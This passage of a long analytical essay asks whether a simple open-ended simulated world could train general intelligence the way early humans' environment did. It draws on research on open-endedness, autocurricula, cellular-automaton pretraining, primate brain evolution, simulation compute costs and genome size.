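Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition of open-endedness that excludes noise. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be game levels, aircraft designs or scientific papers. An observer studies the first t of them and then tries to predict a later one, number n. Write ℓ(t, n) for the observer's average error. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

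- Novelty: for every t and every n > t, there is a later m > n with ℓ(t, m) > ℓ(t, n).
- Learnability: for every n and every t < u < n, ℓ(u, n) < ℓ(t, n).

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying will always have a more surprising artifact ahead. Learnability means that studying for longer always improves the observer's prediction of any given later artifact.

Random noise is not open-ended. Someone watching static on a television soon learns that every dot is as likely to be black as white, and after that no screen is harder to predict than any other, so the static stops being novel. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that keeps switching to a new and unrelated kind of noise. Each switch is surprising, but watching the earlier channels does not help anyone predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

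A fixed maze fails on novelty once the walker knows the map. Making the maze larger only postpones that moment.

Biological evolution does much better on both novelty and learnability. It produces novelty, since a biologist who had seen only bacteria would find a fish hard to predict and a parrot harder. It is learnable because descendants mostly resemble their ancestors. Hughes and colleagues make the same point about POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses by small mutations, so that a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. But evolution can't strictly meet the learnability condition, because studying dinosaurs for another million years would not have helped anyone foresee what lived after the asteroid. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that tolerates occasional exceptions, which evolution plausibly meets.

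Human science counts as open-ended for a similar reason. A student who knows Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to follow. This depends on the student remembering what they read. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many earlier articles they have read. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human technology stays open-ended for humans only because people compress what they know into a form they can collectively remember.

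Whether an environment is simple, rich or open-ended depends on the observer. A player who already knew perfect play in Go, for example, would never find AlphaZero's moves novel. In the argument from early humans, the relevant observer is the agent in training.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, give a less strict definition, which requires only that a process produce, from time to time and without end, something an observer considers new. They wanted to isolate one elementary property because earlier definitions had combined open-endedness with others, such as autonomy and curiosity. Their definition leaves the observer to decide whether noise counts as new. The stricter definition suits the question about simple environments better, because an agent gains nothing from what it cannot learn.

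Sigaud and colleagues also describe two research traditions that differ on where open-endedness comes from. In one, the environment keeps producing new problems. In the other, the agent sets its own goals out of curiosity, as a child with sand and sticks invents game after game. If early humans were more like that child, a developer who built only the environment would leave out the curiosity that produces the novelty.

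An environment can be large and varied without being open-ended. Jiang and colleagues point out that a fixed simulator may contain a vast range of tasks and still offer only what its designers built it to simulate. In XLand, a set of simulated worlds with 25 billion task variants, novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models that learn from a fixed body of text, even though that text is larger and more varied than any game. Ten thousand Snake boards with different wallpaper teach nothing new, and a television that keeps changing channel is also varied without being open-ended.

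Open-endedness doesn't guarantee generality. Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as narrow but open-ended to human experts, who found its successive versions surprising and played better after studying them. An environment can produce new, learnable problems for years even if all of them are about Go.

### How other learners make a world demanding

Go is difficult almost entirely because of the opponent. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes et al., 2019) describes a one-player version in which the player puts black stones on an empty 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones around the edge, and once the player finds it there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places a white stone after each black one barely changes the rules, but it creates a game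 that people have played for thousands of years without reaching the limit of skill.

Leibo and colleagues call the resulting process an autocurriculum, a sequence of problems that learners create for one another as they adapt, and that gets harder when all goes well. Suppose Black finds an attack that usually wins. White loses until it finds a defence, and then the attack stops working, so Black has to look for another. Neither player needs curiosity, because each can simply do what has worked best so far and the other's progress will keep pushing it into unfamiliar positions. This can also free players from mediocre habits that reinforce themselves, since opponents learn to exploit them. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), simulated hide-and-seek players drove one another in this way to use boxes and ramps as tools.

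The process can also cycle without progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Even in richer games, a learner may forget how to beat an old strategy, which can then return. Developers usually prevent this by making the learner play against many of its older versions as well as the latest. Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone explain human abilities, because other animals compete and adapt too.

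Each time a Go player's opponent improves during training, the same move has different consequences. By the behavioural test, the player therefore trains in a long series of new environments, even though the rules stay the same. It still learns only to play Go, so environments must be new in the right respects for training in them to produce generality.

### Training models on very short rules

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether data from simple rules can prepare a model for unrelated tasks. The data came from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule sets the new value for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. All are equally short, but they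 behave very differently. Some soon make the whole row uniform, some produce repeating patterns, some look random, and a few produce structures that move and interact. One of these few, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of a selection of rules to predict the next row. The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Zhang and colleagues then froze each model and trained only new input and output layers on four other tasks. In an easy reasoning task, squares changed colour in a set order, and in a hard one, shapes changed colour, turned and moved at once. The other two tasks were to predict the next move in chess games between strong human players and to find the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps.

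Zhang and colleagues measured the complexity of each rule's output by counting the distinct stretches in it, then compared that with how well the models trained on it did. The correlation was 0.73 for easy reasoning, 0.39 for hard reasoning, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Models trained on some of the most random-looking rules, including Rule 150, did worse on hard reasoning and chess. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the most useful data lies between order and chaos, and conjectured that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

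The evidence is much stronger for the first claim than for the second. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in chess scores. Nearly every model became almost perfect at the reasoning tasks with enough practice, so the study compared how many rounds of training each model needed to reach 80 per cent accuracy. The chess task also needed human games. The study, from October 2024, was early work with small models, but it showed that equally short rules can differ greatly in what a model gains from them.

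In later experiments, each simple procedure taught models particular skills, and combining parts of the trained models gave a wider range of skills. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained very small models on Rule 110 and on other simple procedures, such as removing repeated symbols from a list. The Rule 110 model scored 91.0 per cent on adding numbers written backwards but only 10.5 per cent on finding an item in a long sequence. A model combining parts of a Rule 110 model and a list model scored 82.9 per cent on the addition task and 94.4 per cent on the search task.

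*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) also tested Rule 150, comparing it with other automaton rules under identical training settings. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 when an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1. Models trained on it rarely generalised, and with more data they eventually failed even to fit their training examples in the time allowed. A rule that is simple for a person to write down may be among the hardest for a network to learn.

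Training on automata first can also help language models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed rules with small neural networks whose random settings gave each sequence its own rule. To predict a sequence, a model has to work out the rule from what it has seen so far. Models that first trained on 164 million tokens (units of data) of these sequences went on to predict ordinary text up to 6 per cent better by a standard measure. This warm-up helped more than one with ten times as much human text. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. The most useful complexity differed by subject, with simpler automata best for computer code and more complex ones best for web text. But the models still learned mostly from human text, and the largest trained on 98 billion tokens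 of it after the warm-up, about 600 times the amount of automata data. Lee and colleagues leave open whether automata could replace text altogether.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (September 2026) goes furthest towards doing without text. A generator writes small programs, a computer runs them, and a model that starts from random settings learns to predict their output. The generator earns reward for programs near the limit of what the model can currently learn, so the programs change as the model improves. With more training computation, the model got steadily better at predicting natural data, which it never trained on. It also learned to do unfamiliar tasks from a few examples without further training. This is direct evidence that useful general structure can come from a process with short rules and no human examples. The result falls short of general intelligence, since predicting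 data better is different from competence at a wide range of tasks, and the model only predicted sequences and never acted in a world.

### Which kinds of simplicity the argument can use

If "simple" means only that the rules are short, the argument is trivial. A program of a few lines can generate every possible computer program and run them all, a few steps at a time. If a computer could in principle simulate the world in which people evolved, this short program would eventually simulate it too. An environment with short rules would then produce general intelligence, but nobody could run enough of the computation or find the right part of it.

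If "simple" means that the environment has few reachable situations, the conclusion that simple open-ended environments can produce general intelligence is false. Such an environment soon runs out of new tasks, so it cannot be open-ended, and an agent can do perfectly well by memorising the right action for each situation.

An environment that is "simple" in the sense of needing little skill also fails, at least for agents that learn from reward. Once an agent can earn all the reward with an easy habit, it has no incentive to learn more. The reward can be easy to earn at first as long as it gets harder to earn as the agent improves, as in Go against an opponent who stays equally matched.

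The argument can use short rules if, within an amount of computation that developers can afford, those rules lead the agent into situations that call for many different skills, and the skill needed keeps rising. The conclusion is then a substantial claim that could turn out either way. Premise 2 also becomes harder to establish, because what people learned on the savannah would have to come from something as compact as a set of rules and rivals, and not from its particular plants, animals and weather.

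## Whether the early human environment was simple

A forager's world had lions, droughts, poisonous roots and quarrelsome relatives, so it may not have been simple even though it had no books, machines or cities. A mind that could handle these problems was useful. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) generalized this idea in *Naturalism and teleology* as the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that cognition exists to let an agent deal with a complex environment. If that is right, a mind as capable as ours presumably came from a very complex environment, and premise 2 looks false.

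How far the thesis undermines the argument depends on what counts as complex. The neuroscientist Anil Seth explains in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* that Godfrey-Smith means variety by complexity, so something is complex if it has many different states and simple if it is all the same. For thinking to be worthwhile, though, some of the variation must affect the animal's well-being without being directly visible, and something the animal can observe must be a reliable guide to it. Antelope herds meet both conditions because they move about, which matters to a hungry forager, and leave hoofprints that show where they went. A forager could find antelope that never moved by habitually walking to the same valley, and skill in tracking would be useless if the wind erased every print at once.

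The thesis also holds that complexity is necessary for cognition but not sufficient. Baboons and warthogs faced the same droughts and predators as early humans but did not develop human-level intelligence.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, give complexity a mathematical definition. They consider an animal, such as a jellyfish, that can either flee or stay put when a predator may be near:

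complexity = [(C − F) × (1 − p)] / [(H − M) × p]

Here p is the chance that a predator is present. If one is, the animal gets H for fleeing and M for staying. If none is, it gets C for staying and F for fleeing. The top line is the average loss from fleeing needlessly, and the bottom line is the average loss from ignoring a predator. Turner and colleagues assume that the loss from ignoring a predator is larger, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

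Suppose a predator is present a tenth of the time, ignoring it reduces fitness by 90 units, and fleeing needlessly reduces it by 5. The complexity is (5 × 0.9) / (90 × 0.1), or 0.5. If ignoring a predator reduced fitness by 900 units, the complexity would be 0.05, and the animal might as well flee all the time. When the complexity is near 1, the two mistakes reduce fitness by about the same amount on average, and even a poor sense organ can be worth having. Turner and colleagues found that animals could also begin to use information in moderately regular environments if their biases suited the surroundings.

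The formula measures only how much the best action depends on the situation, not physical details such as the number of tree species, so a game made of coloured tiles could score as high as a forest. The model covers a single choice by an animal that never learns, so we can't use it to determine how much complexity a human mind requires. But it does imply that a supporter of premise 2 can accept the environmental complexity thesis. The premise is threatened only if human intelligence in particular needed a kind of variety that a compact world cannot supply.

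### What made human brains grow

Brains roughly tripled in size between the australopiths, early relatives that lived in Africa millions of years ago, and modern humans. According to *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, the brain is about 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Researchers have proposed several benefits that could have outweighed this energy use, and each suggests that different parts of the environment mattered.

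*Grounding an Ecological Theory of Artificial Intelligence in Human Evolution* (Nisioti, Jodogne-del Litto and Moulin-Frier, 2021) contrasts an older theory, in which a particular change of habitat favoured walking upright, with newer ones in which the variability of the East African climate itself shaped human evolution. Selection can make the right behaviour innate when conditions stay the same, but an animal does better if it can learn when conditions change noticeably from one generation to the next but slowly within a lifetime. In dry periods, a species that could eat many things would find some food, while a specialist might lose its only source.

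If climate was the main cause, that would support premise 4, because a developer can easily change the rainfall in a simulated world. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the framework, treats the rate of change as a setting to tune, fast enough that learning helps but not so fast that inborn habits become useless. The evidence that climate was the main cause is weak, though. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* reports that skull capacity correlates with climate variability, harsh conditions and parasites, but that all of these matter much less than population density.

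Most of the debate over why primates evolved large brains has been about food and social life. According to ecological explanations, large brains helped primates find and process food, for example by remembering where trees were in fruit. According to social explanations, they helped primates keep track of allies and rivals. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared 144 primate species, using a regression that controlled for body size and the resemblance between related species, and found that diet predicted brain size but their measures of social life did not.

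Later studies again found some role for social life. *Why big brains?* (2021) still linked brain size most consistently to diet, but also linked it to two measures of sociality. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues objected that the usual regression assumes a species adapts instantly to a new way of life, so they also estimated the speed of adaptation, using 128 species. Their best model combined mating system, group size and whether a species was a specialised leaf-eater. More complex social lives went with larger brains, and leaf-eating went with smaller ones. Together these factors explained 31 per cent of the variation that body size left unexplained. Body size accounts for around 80 per cent of the total, so this is about 6 per cent of all the variation in primate brain size.

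Grabowski and colleagues also suggest a different reason for the link between diet and brain size, which is that leaves take a lot of digesting and may leave leaf-eaters less energy for their brains. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (July 2026) supports an explanation based on energy. Species with more fruit in their diet had larger brains for their size, and the paper describes fruit as fuel for brain tissue, which needs about 20 times as much energy as other body tissue. The correlation was 0.415, which accounts for about a sixth of the variation, and the data came from only two dozen comparisons. If diet mattered mainly as fuel, an artificial agent needs no substitute for it, because the developer supplies its power, but if diet mattered because fruit is hard to find, the developer has to build something equally hard to find.

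Comparisons between species cannot show whether large groups favour large brains or large brains make large groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to identify causes by calculating what brain size would evolve under different conditions. Their model follows a female who divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which she uses to obtain energy. The model's figures for the energy needed to grow and maintain a brain come mostly from measurements of people.

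In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female uses her skills on four kinds of challenge: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. They searched the possible mixtures for the one that produced adult brains and bodies of human size. The best fit was about 60 per cent getting food alone, 30 per cent getting it with a partner and 10 per cent competition between pairs, with almost no competition between individuals.

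In the model, cooperation made brains smaller because individuals could rely on a partner's skills in place of their own. Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but in bodies smaller than ours. When such competition was common, energy could become so hard to obtain that growing a large brain or body was not worthwhile.

In the model, human-sized brains evolved mainly in response to ecological challenges. This weakens the case that competition with rivals alone could improve an artificial agent the way playing opponents improves a Go player. But the results don't show that the natural environment had to be rich. The model represents ecological challenges as a curve relating skill to energy, with no plants or animals, and a simulated world could in principle have the same curve.

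In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when extra skill kept bringing in a good deal of extra energy as a young person learned. They suggest that culture may have kept learning worthwhile, since there was always more to learn from other people. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) goes further and models culture as a driver of brain growth in its own right. On either account, a small world where a learner soon runs out of useful skills to learn would lack something important to the evolution of human-sized brains.

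The 60–30–10 mixture is uncertain. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) searched for the proportions that best fitted adult brain and body sizes, and they say they know of no data on how early humans divided their time. The model also conflicts with parts of the fossil record. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size far too early, and simulated *Homo habilis* brains fluctuate between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

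More surprisingly, the same analysis found that natural selection in the model favours more mature ovarian follicles, which make a female more fertile, rather than large brains as such. Brains grow as a by-product because brain size and follicle number are linked in development. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) still attributes brain expansion to more challenges faced alone and to learning that keeps bringing benefits for longer, so the environment can affect brain size without directly favouring larger brains.

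Brain size is also only a rough measure of general intelligence, and none of these models tests whether a large-brained creature could learn algebra. Even so, the ecological, social and cultural accounts all describe a life that rewarded learning a lot. The early human environment was therefore almost certainly not simple in the sense of needing little skill. But brain-size studies can't show whether a compact set of rules could produce its demands.

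### The features a developer might have to copy

Richard Ngo listed traits of humans and their surroundings that might have helped steer them towards general intelligence. He added that the list was surely incomplete because researchers know so little about human evolution. If people became generally intelligent only because many such traits came together, an easy-path environment will be hard to build. Some traits would be harder to reproduce than others, as five of them show.

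| Trait | How it may have helped | Building it into software |
|---|---|---|
| Large groups | There were more people to cooperate with, compete with and learn from. | Easy to start, since a developer can run many copies of one agent. The cost rises with every copy. |
| Cooked meat | It supplied energy for a large brain. | Unnecessary as fuel. The planning that goes into a hunt is much harder to reproduce. |
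| Teaching | A child could learn in a day what someone else had taken years to work out. | Letting agents watch one another is easy. Making it worth an agent's while to teach is harder, and the teacher must first know something useful. |
| Dexterous fingers | People could act on almost any idea about sticks, stone or fibre. | Hard. The simulation has to work out what happens when an agent bends, splits or ties things in ways nobody planned. |
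| Voice | People could share plans and explanations. | A channel for sending symbols is easy to add. Getting the symbols to mean something is hard, because a signal is useless until a listener understands it. |

Simulating the flexible interaction that fingers allow may be the most serious problem. Ngo expected this to be very difficult and noted that even the best video games fell far short of it. In a typical game, an agent makes a scraper by selecting "stone" and "stick". A person making a real one has to choose a suitable lump of stone, hold it at an angle and hit it in the right place, and can then use the waste flakes for something else. Ngo doubts that a larger brain would have taken many animals very far, partly because their limbs aren't flexible enough for them to benefit from such tools.

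Language would be much easier to supply if the agent could learn from human text, as Ngo pointed out, because it would not have to invent language. But an agent trained from scratch cannot do this. Other traits on the list, such as a long childhood, look easy to imitate crudely. A developer can protect a young agent from predators for a year, but it is much less obvious how to reproduce what a child gets from a parent.

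### One set of rules and plenty to learn

In 2021 DeepMind reported that agents trained in XLand could handle many games they had never encountered. In an online discussion of the result, one participant complained that XLand's laws of physics were always the same, so its agents could generalize only across world layouts and goals. Another replied that this was no great limitation, because humans and all their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws.

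The critic answered that people had not evolved knowing everything those laws imply. A Bronze Age blacksmith knew a great deal about how metals behave, and none of that knowledge was genetic. Some of it came from other people, but somebody had to discover it first. So although the laws of physics never changed, they still gave the smith new things to learn.

The critic had the stronger argument. The important factor is how much a world leaves each individual to discover, and a world with fixed laws can leave almost nothing. If every ramp in a game behaves the same way, training can build the right habit into the agent over billions of steps, and the agent need not learn anything about ramps during its own life. Real materials vary. Flint breaks cleanly while sandstone crumbles, so a forager who moved to a new valley had to learn how the local stone behaved. A developer can get this effect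 without a new physics for every training run, but the rules must have too many consequences for the agent to absorb in advance.

A developer could also vary the rules from one world to the next, but too much variety can lead an agent to learn things that are useless in the real world. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent learning to follow driving directions from a teacher who sometimes assumes a strange geometry and tells it to "drive until these parallel streets intersect". An ideal learner in that world would spend time working out which geometry each teacher assumed, an effort that would be wasted on a real road. By this argument, premise 4 requires a world that varies in roughly the ways ours does, which is a stronger requirement than unpredictability.

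Some people think such a world would be quite cheap to build. In a discussion of Clune's proposal for algorithms that generate their own training environments, one commenter doubted that simulating anything as complex as the real world would be easy, and another offered Minecraft as a counterexample. By a generous estimate, Minecraft took 25 developers ten years, and one person wrote the core of the early game in two years of spare time. On this view, a small, competent team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a world about as complex as the one our ancestors lived in.

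That reasoning supports the first half of its conclusion much better than the second. Ten years of work by 25 people is 250 person-years, which a large AI company could easily afford. Minecraft also allows things its authors never planned, such as the working computers players have built from its electrical components. But a player making an axe follows a fixed recipe, and the game has nothing like the smith's metals. Its animals are few and stupid, and its human players are already intelligent when they start. Nobody has shown that the game would produce that intelligence in an agent that started without it.

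### A world larger than the agent

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed doubt simulated worlds for a more general reason. According to their "big world hypothesis", the real world is too complex for any agent to grasp in full or for any simulator to reproduce. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and must keep correcting its approximation. They restated the hypothesis in 2026 while describing their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they also consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

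The hypothesis is that the world is larger than both the agent and the simulator, and these two claims have different consequences. A small program can provide a world larger than the agent. For example, no Go player can memorise the right move for every position, and an agent living among others of its own size cannot hold a complete model of even one of them. So a compact simulation could keep an agent learning for a very long time, which is a large part of what Sutton and Javed want.

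The real world is larger than any simulator, so a simulated environment will always leave something out. If the missing part is what made people generally intelligent, premise 4 fails.

A natural reply is that an agent needs only the detail that affects its success. Godfrey-Smith's conditions suggest this, since variation that doesn't affect an animal's well-being gives it no reason to think. Seth retells a story from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon about an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks intricate, but the ant is only turning away from clumps of sand, so simulating every grain on the beach would not make it any cleverer.

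Nobody can say in advance which details of an environment will matter. For most of prehistory, it made little difference that certain green stones contain copper, but it mattered a great deal once people learned to smelt metal. A developer who reasonably left out the chemistry of rocks because foragers never used it would have made a world in which no agent could discover metal.

This matters less for the argument about early humans than it seems to. If premise 1 is true, foragers had the capacity to learn smelting before anyone smelted anything. The chemistry of copper ore cannot have produced that capacity, because it played no part in their lives. A training world could leave it out and still produce an agent able to learn metallurgy later, in a different environment. Only the details that foragers dealt with could have shaped their minds. There are still many of these, and Ngo's attempt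 to list some of them shows how hard it is to tell which are important.

### What it costs to run the world

The work of writing a simulated world is separate from the computation needed to run it. In a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable model. For training on long tasks, she multiplied the computation needed to run the model for one second, the length of each task in seconds, and a number of training examples that grew with the size of the model. She did not include any computation for running the environment.

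The assumption is plainly reasonable for models trained on text, because showing a stored sentence takes almost no computation. Cotra was less sure about rich simulated worlds but thought it would probably hold for them too. As she understood it, running a game-playing agent took about as much computation as running the game, and those agents were far from perfect, so developers could make the agent much larger without needing a game that took more computation to run. If the world had to contain other intelligent agents, they could be copies of the model in training.

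One of Cotra's estimates assumed that training would take as much computation as all animal brains have done over evolutionary history. In 2022 a critic objected that this was too low, even as an estimate of what repeating evolution would take. What a neuron does depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a simulation of evolution would have to include the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. A computer that runs Minecraft comfortably can do roughly 500 billion calculations a second. A supercomputer built solely to model the atmosphere can do 60 million billion, about 120,000 times as many, and it models nothing on the ground. The critic did not know where between these two figures the computation needed to simulate a world capable of producing intelligence would fall, or whether it would exceed both.

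By Cotra's figures, all the animal brains alive at one moment perform about 10²⁵ calculations a second. A defender of the estimate calculated that using another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would raise the total by less than half, which is small beside the other uncertainties. Spread over the Earth's surface, the extra computation comes to nearly a trillion calculations a second for every 10-by-10-metre square, which is less than an ordinary graphics card can do.

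The same budget looks less adequate for small creatures. Cotra's estimate includes about 10²¹ tiny animals such as nematode worms, and dividing the budget among them leaves about 4,000 calculations a second to simulate everything each worm touches. The defender thought the simulation could ignore the worms and concentrate computation around larger animals. That is plausible, but it assumes that the small-scale world contributes little, which is part of what the critic questioned in asking how much of the world a simulation can leave out.

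The argument about early humans does not require simulating a whole planet. An environment with short rules and few moving parts would take little compute to run, and Cotra's assumption suits it well. The other agents, which can supply most of the challenge in such an environment, are harder to run. Each is a full copy of the model, and agents that respond to one another must stay synchronized, so a developer cannot freely split their training across separate machines. A simple environment with many capable agents may therefore be among the easiest to write but among the slowest to train in.

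## Evolution and childhood as training

The resources needed to train agents in a simple world full of other agents depend on how long the training must last, and so on which part of human history it is supposed to repeat. Premise 3 is that the early human environment produced general intelligence "by selection or by learning". Selection changed genes over hundreds of millions of years, while learning changes a single brain over one childhood. A developer copying childhood would need one agent and about twenty years of experience. Copying evolution would require an immense number of agents, almost none of which would affect the result.

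### A loop inside a loop

In meta-learning, or learning to learn, researchers deliberately build a slow process around a fast one. The slow process, called the outer loop, shapes a learner. The fast process, called the inner loop, is the learning that this learner then does by itself.

Suppose an agent faces two levers, one of which gives a reward more often. After 100 pulls, a new pair replaces them, and the better lever is equally likely to be on either side.

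1. The outer loop starts with a learner whose settings are random.
2. The learner pulls the levers 100 times and keeps what it finds out in its memory. This is the inner loop.
3. The outer loop adds up the reward from all 100 pulls and adjusts the settings slightly, so that the learner would have collected more.
4. The outer loop wipes the memory, brings in a new pair of levers and goes back to step 2, perhaps millions of times.

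A learner that always pulls the left lever picks the better one only half the time. The settings that score best make the learner try both levers and then stay with the one that seems better. Nobody programmed that strategy, and the outer loop never stored which lever was better in any pair, because that information would not have helped with the next pair. DeepMind's AdA agent is a much larger example. It learned in this way to work out unfamiliar simulated tasks within minutes.

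In symbols, if θ stands for the settings that the outer loop controls, it looks for the θ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

score(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀]

The average E covers all the pairs of levers the learner might meet, so a learner scores high only by doing well on pairs it has never seen. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier match the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to an animal's development. They note that either loop can use almost any method. Some researchers use an evolutionary algorithm for the outer loop and ordinary neural-network training for the inner loop, and others use ordinary training for both.

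In animals the cycle goes as follows. A generation is born, its members learn for as long as they live, and then they die and everything they learned is lost. Some have left more offspring than others, so the next generation starts with a slightly different mix of genes. The essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* puts a number on the imbalance. If a brain adjusts itself only twice a second, a person goes through about 1.2 billion adjustments in the 20 years it takes evolution to make one. (Humans escape part of the loss through teaching and imitation, which pass some learning on directly.)

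The essay, which rejects the idea that AI abilities must leap ahead as human abilities did, argues that AI training has nothing like this structure, because no developer would use a billion times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one and then delete the result. One well-known meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of it. The objection is fair against anyone who expects ordinary training to retrace evolution. But as the lever example shows, a model with a memory that trains on many different tasks can come to learn within each task without anyone designing a second loop, so the essay overstates the contrast with ordinary training.

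The essay makes a point in passing that matters more for premise 3. It argues that a child born today is a fresh training run in a new environment, rather than a mind that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. Evolution on the savannah gave humans the capacity for algebra, but children learn it through lessons.

### How much computation evolution did

Evolution, viewed as a training run, was extremely long. Cotra's 2020 report estimated its total computation by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animal brains do in a second. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation in full.

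Cotra put the time at about 600 million years, because nearly all animals have neurons and the animal kingdom is roughly that old. She rounded this to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode worm, or 10,000 calculations a second. With 10²¹ such creatures alive at once, that gives her figure of 10²⁵ calculations a second, and 10⁴¹ in all. Large brains hardly affect the total. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ calculations a second each come to 7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than her 10²⁵, and for most of history there were far fewer people.

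The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The largest runs of 2026 are probably a little above 10²⁷. Evolution's total, about 10⁴¹, is about 100 trillion times that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, and would reach 10⁴¹ in about 20 years if that growth continued. It won't, because training costs are also growing 3.5-fold a year, which over 20 years would multiply today's cost by nearly 80 billion. If budgets stayed the same and the computation a given sum buys kept growing at its recent rate of 49 per cent a year, reaching 10⁴¹ would take about 80 years.

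Cotra's figure is rough, and people have tried to check it in quite different ways. In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt start from the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. They convert it into calculations at the human brain's rate, which gives an upper limit of 6 × 10⁴⁰, and at the whole body's rate, which gives 2 × 10⁴⁰. If these limits are right, Cotra's estimate was too high by a factor of two to five. Other disagreements that Ahuja and Schmidt collected are much larger. One critic would raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude to allow for selection effects, and another would simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule, which takes 10⁶⁰ calculations.

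A developer would probably need far less than 10⁴¹, for two reasons. Evolution gets very little information from each life, roughly how many offspring an animal left. For every example, neural-network training calculates which way to adjust each of billions of settings. Most of evolution's computation also took place in worms going about their ordinary lives.

A supporter of premise 3 could shorten the run much further by counting only our own lineage since it split from the chimpanzees'. Suppose that 100,000 of these ancestors were alive at any time over six million years, and that each had a brain as powerful as ours, which is an overestimate. They would have done about 2 × 10³⁴ calculations, which is five million times fewer than Cotra's total but still about 20 million times more than a large training run in 2026.

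The problem with this shortcut is that our ancestors six million years ago already had the eyes, memory, curiosity and social sense of an ape, while an agent that starts from random settings has none of these. So if selection produced general intelligence, the early human environment only completed a process that earlier environments had begun. Anyone who credits a single environment with the whole process has to count ancient seas and forests as part of that environment, which makes premise 2 much harder to believe.

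### What a genome has room for

Each child inherits the results of evolution through a genome, which is small. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which would fit on two compact discs.

Most of the human genome seems to do little. By comparing mammal genomes, geneticists have estimated that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of it, or 60 megabytes. Between 1 and 2 per cent of the genome, around 10 megabytes, codes for proteins. Those 60 megabytes have to include the instructions for livers, bones and an immune system as well as the brain.

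An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 12,500 gigabytes, about 200,000 times more than the working part of the genome can hold. The genome therefore cannot list the brain's connections, and most of the detail in an adult brain must come from elsewhere.

The part that sets humans apart from chimpanzees is smaller still. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage. If 8 per cent of them matter, that leaves about 1.4 million. Recording the position and new letter of each change takes about 33 bits, so a complete list would fill about 6 megabytes, much of it unrelated to brains. Whatever makes people so much better at learning than chimpanzees must therefore have a fairly short description. Bigger brains and a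 longer childhood would fit that limit, because a few changes to the timing of growth could produce both, but a large store of innate facts about the savannah would not.

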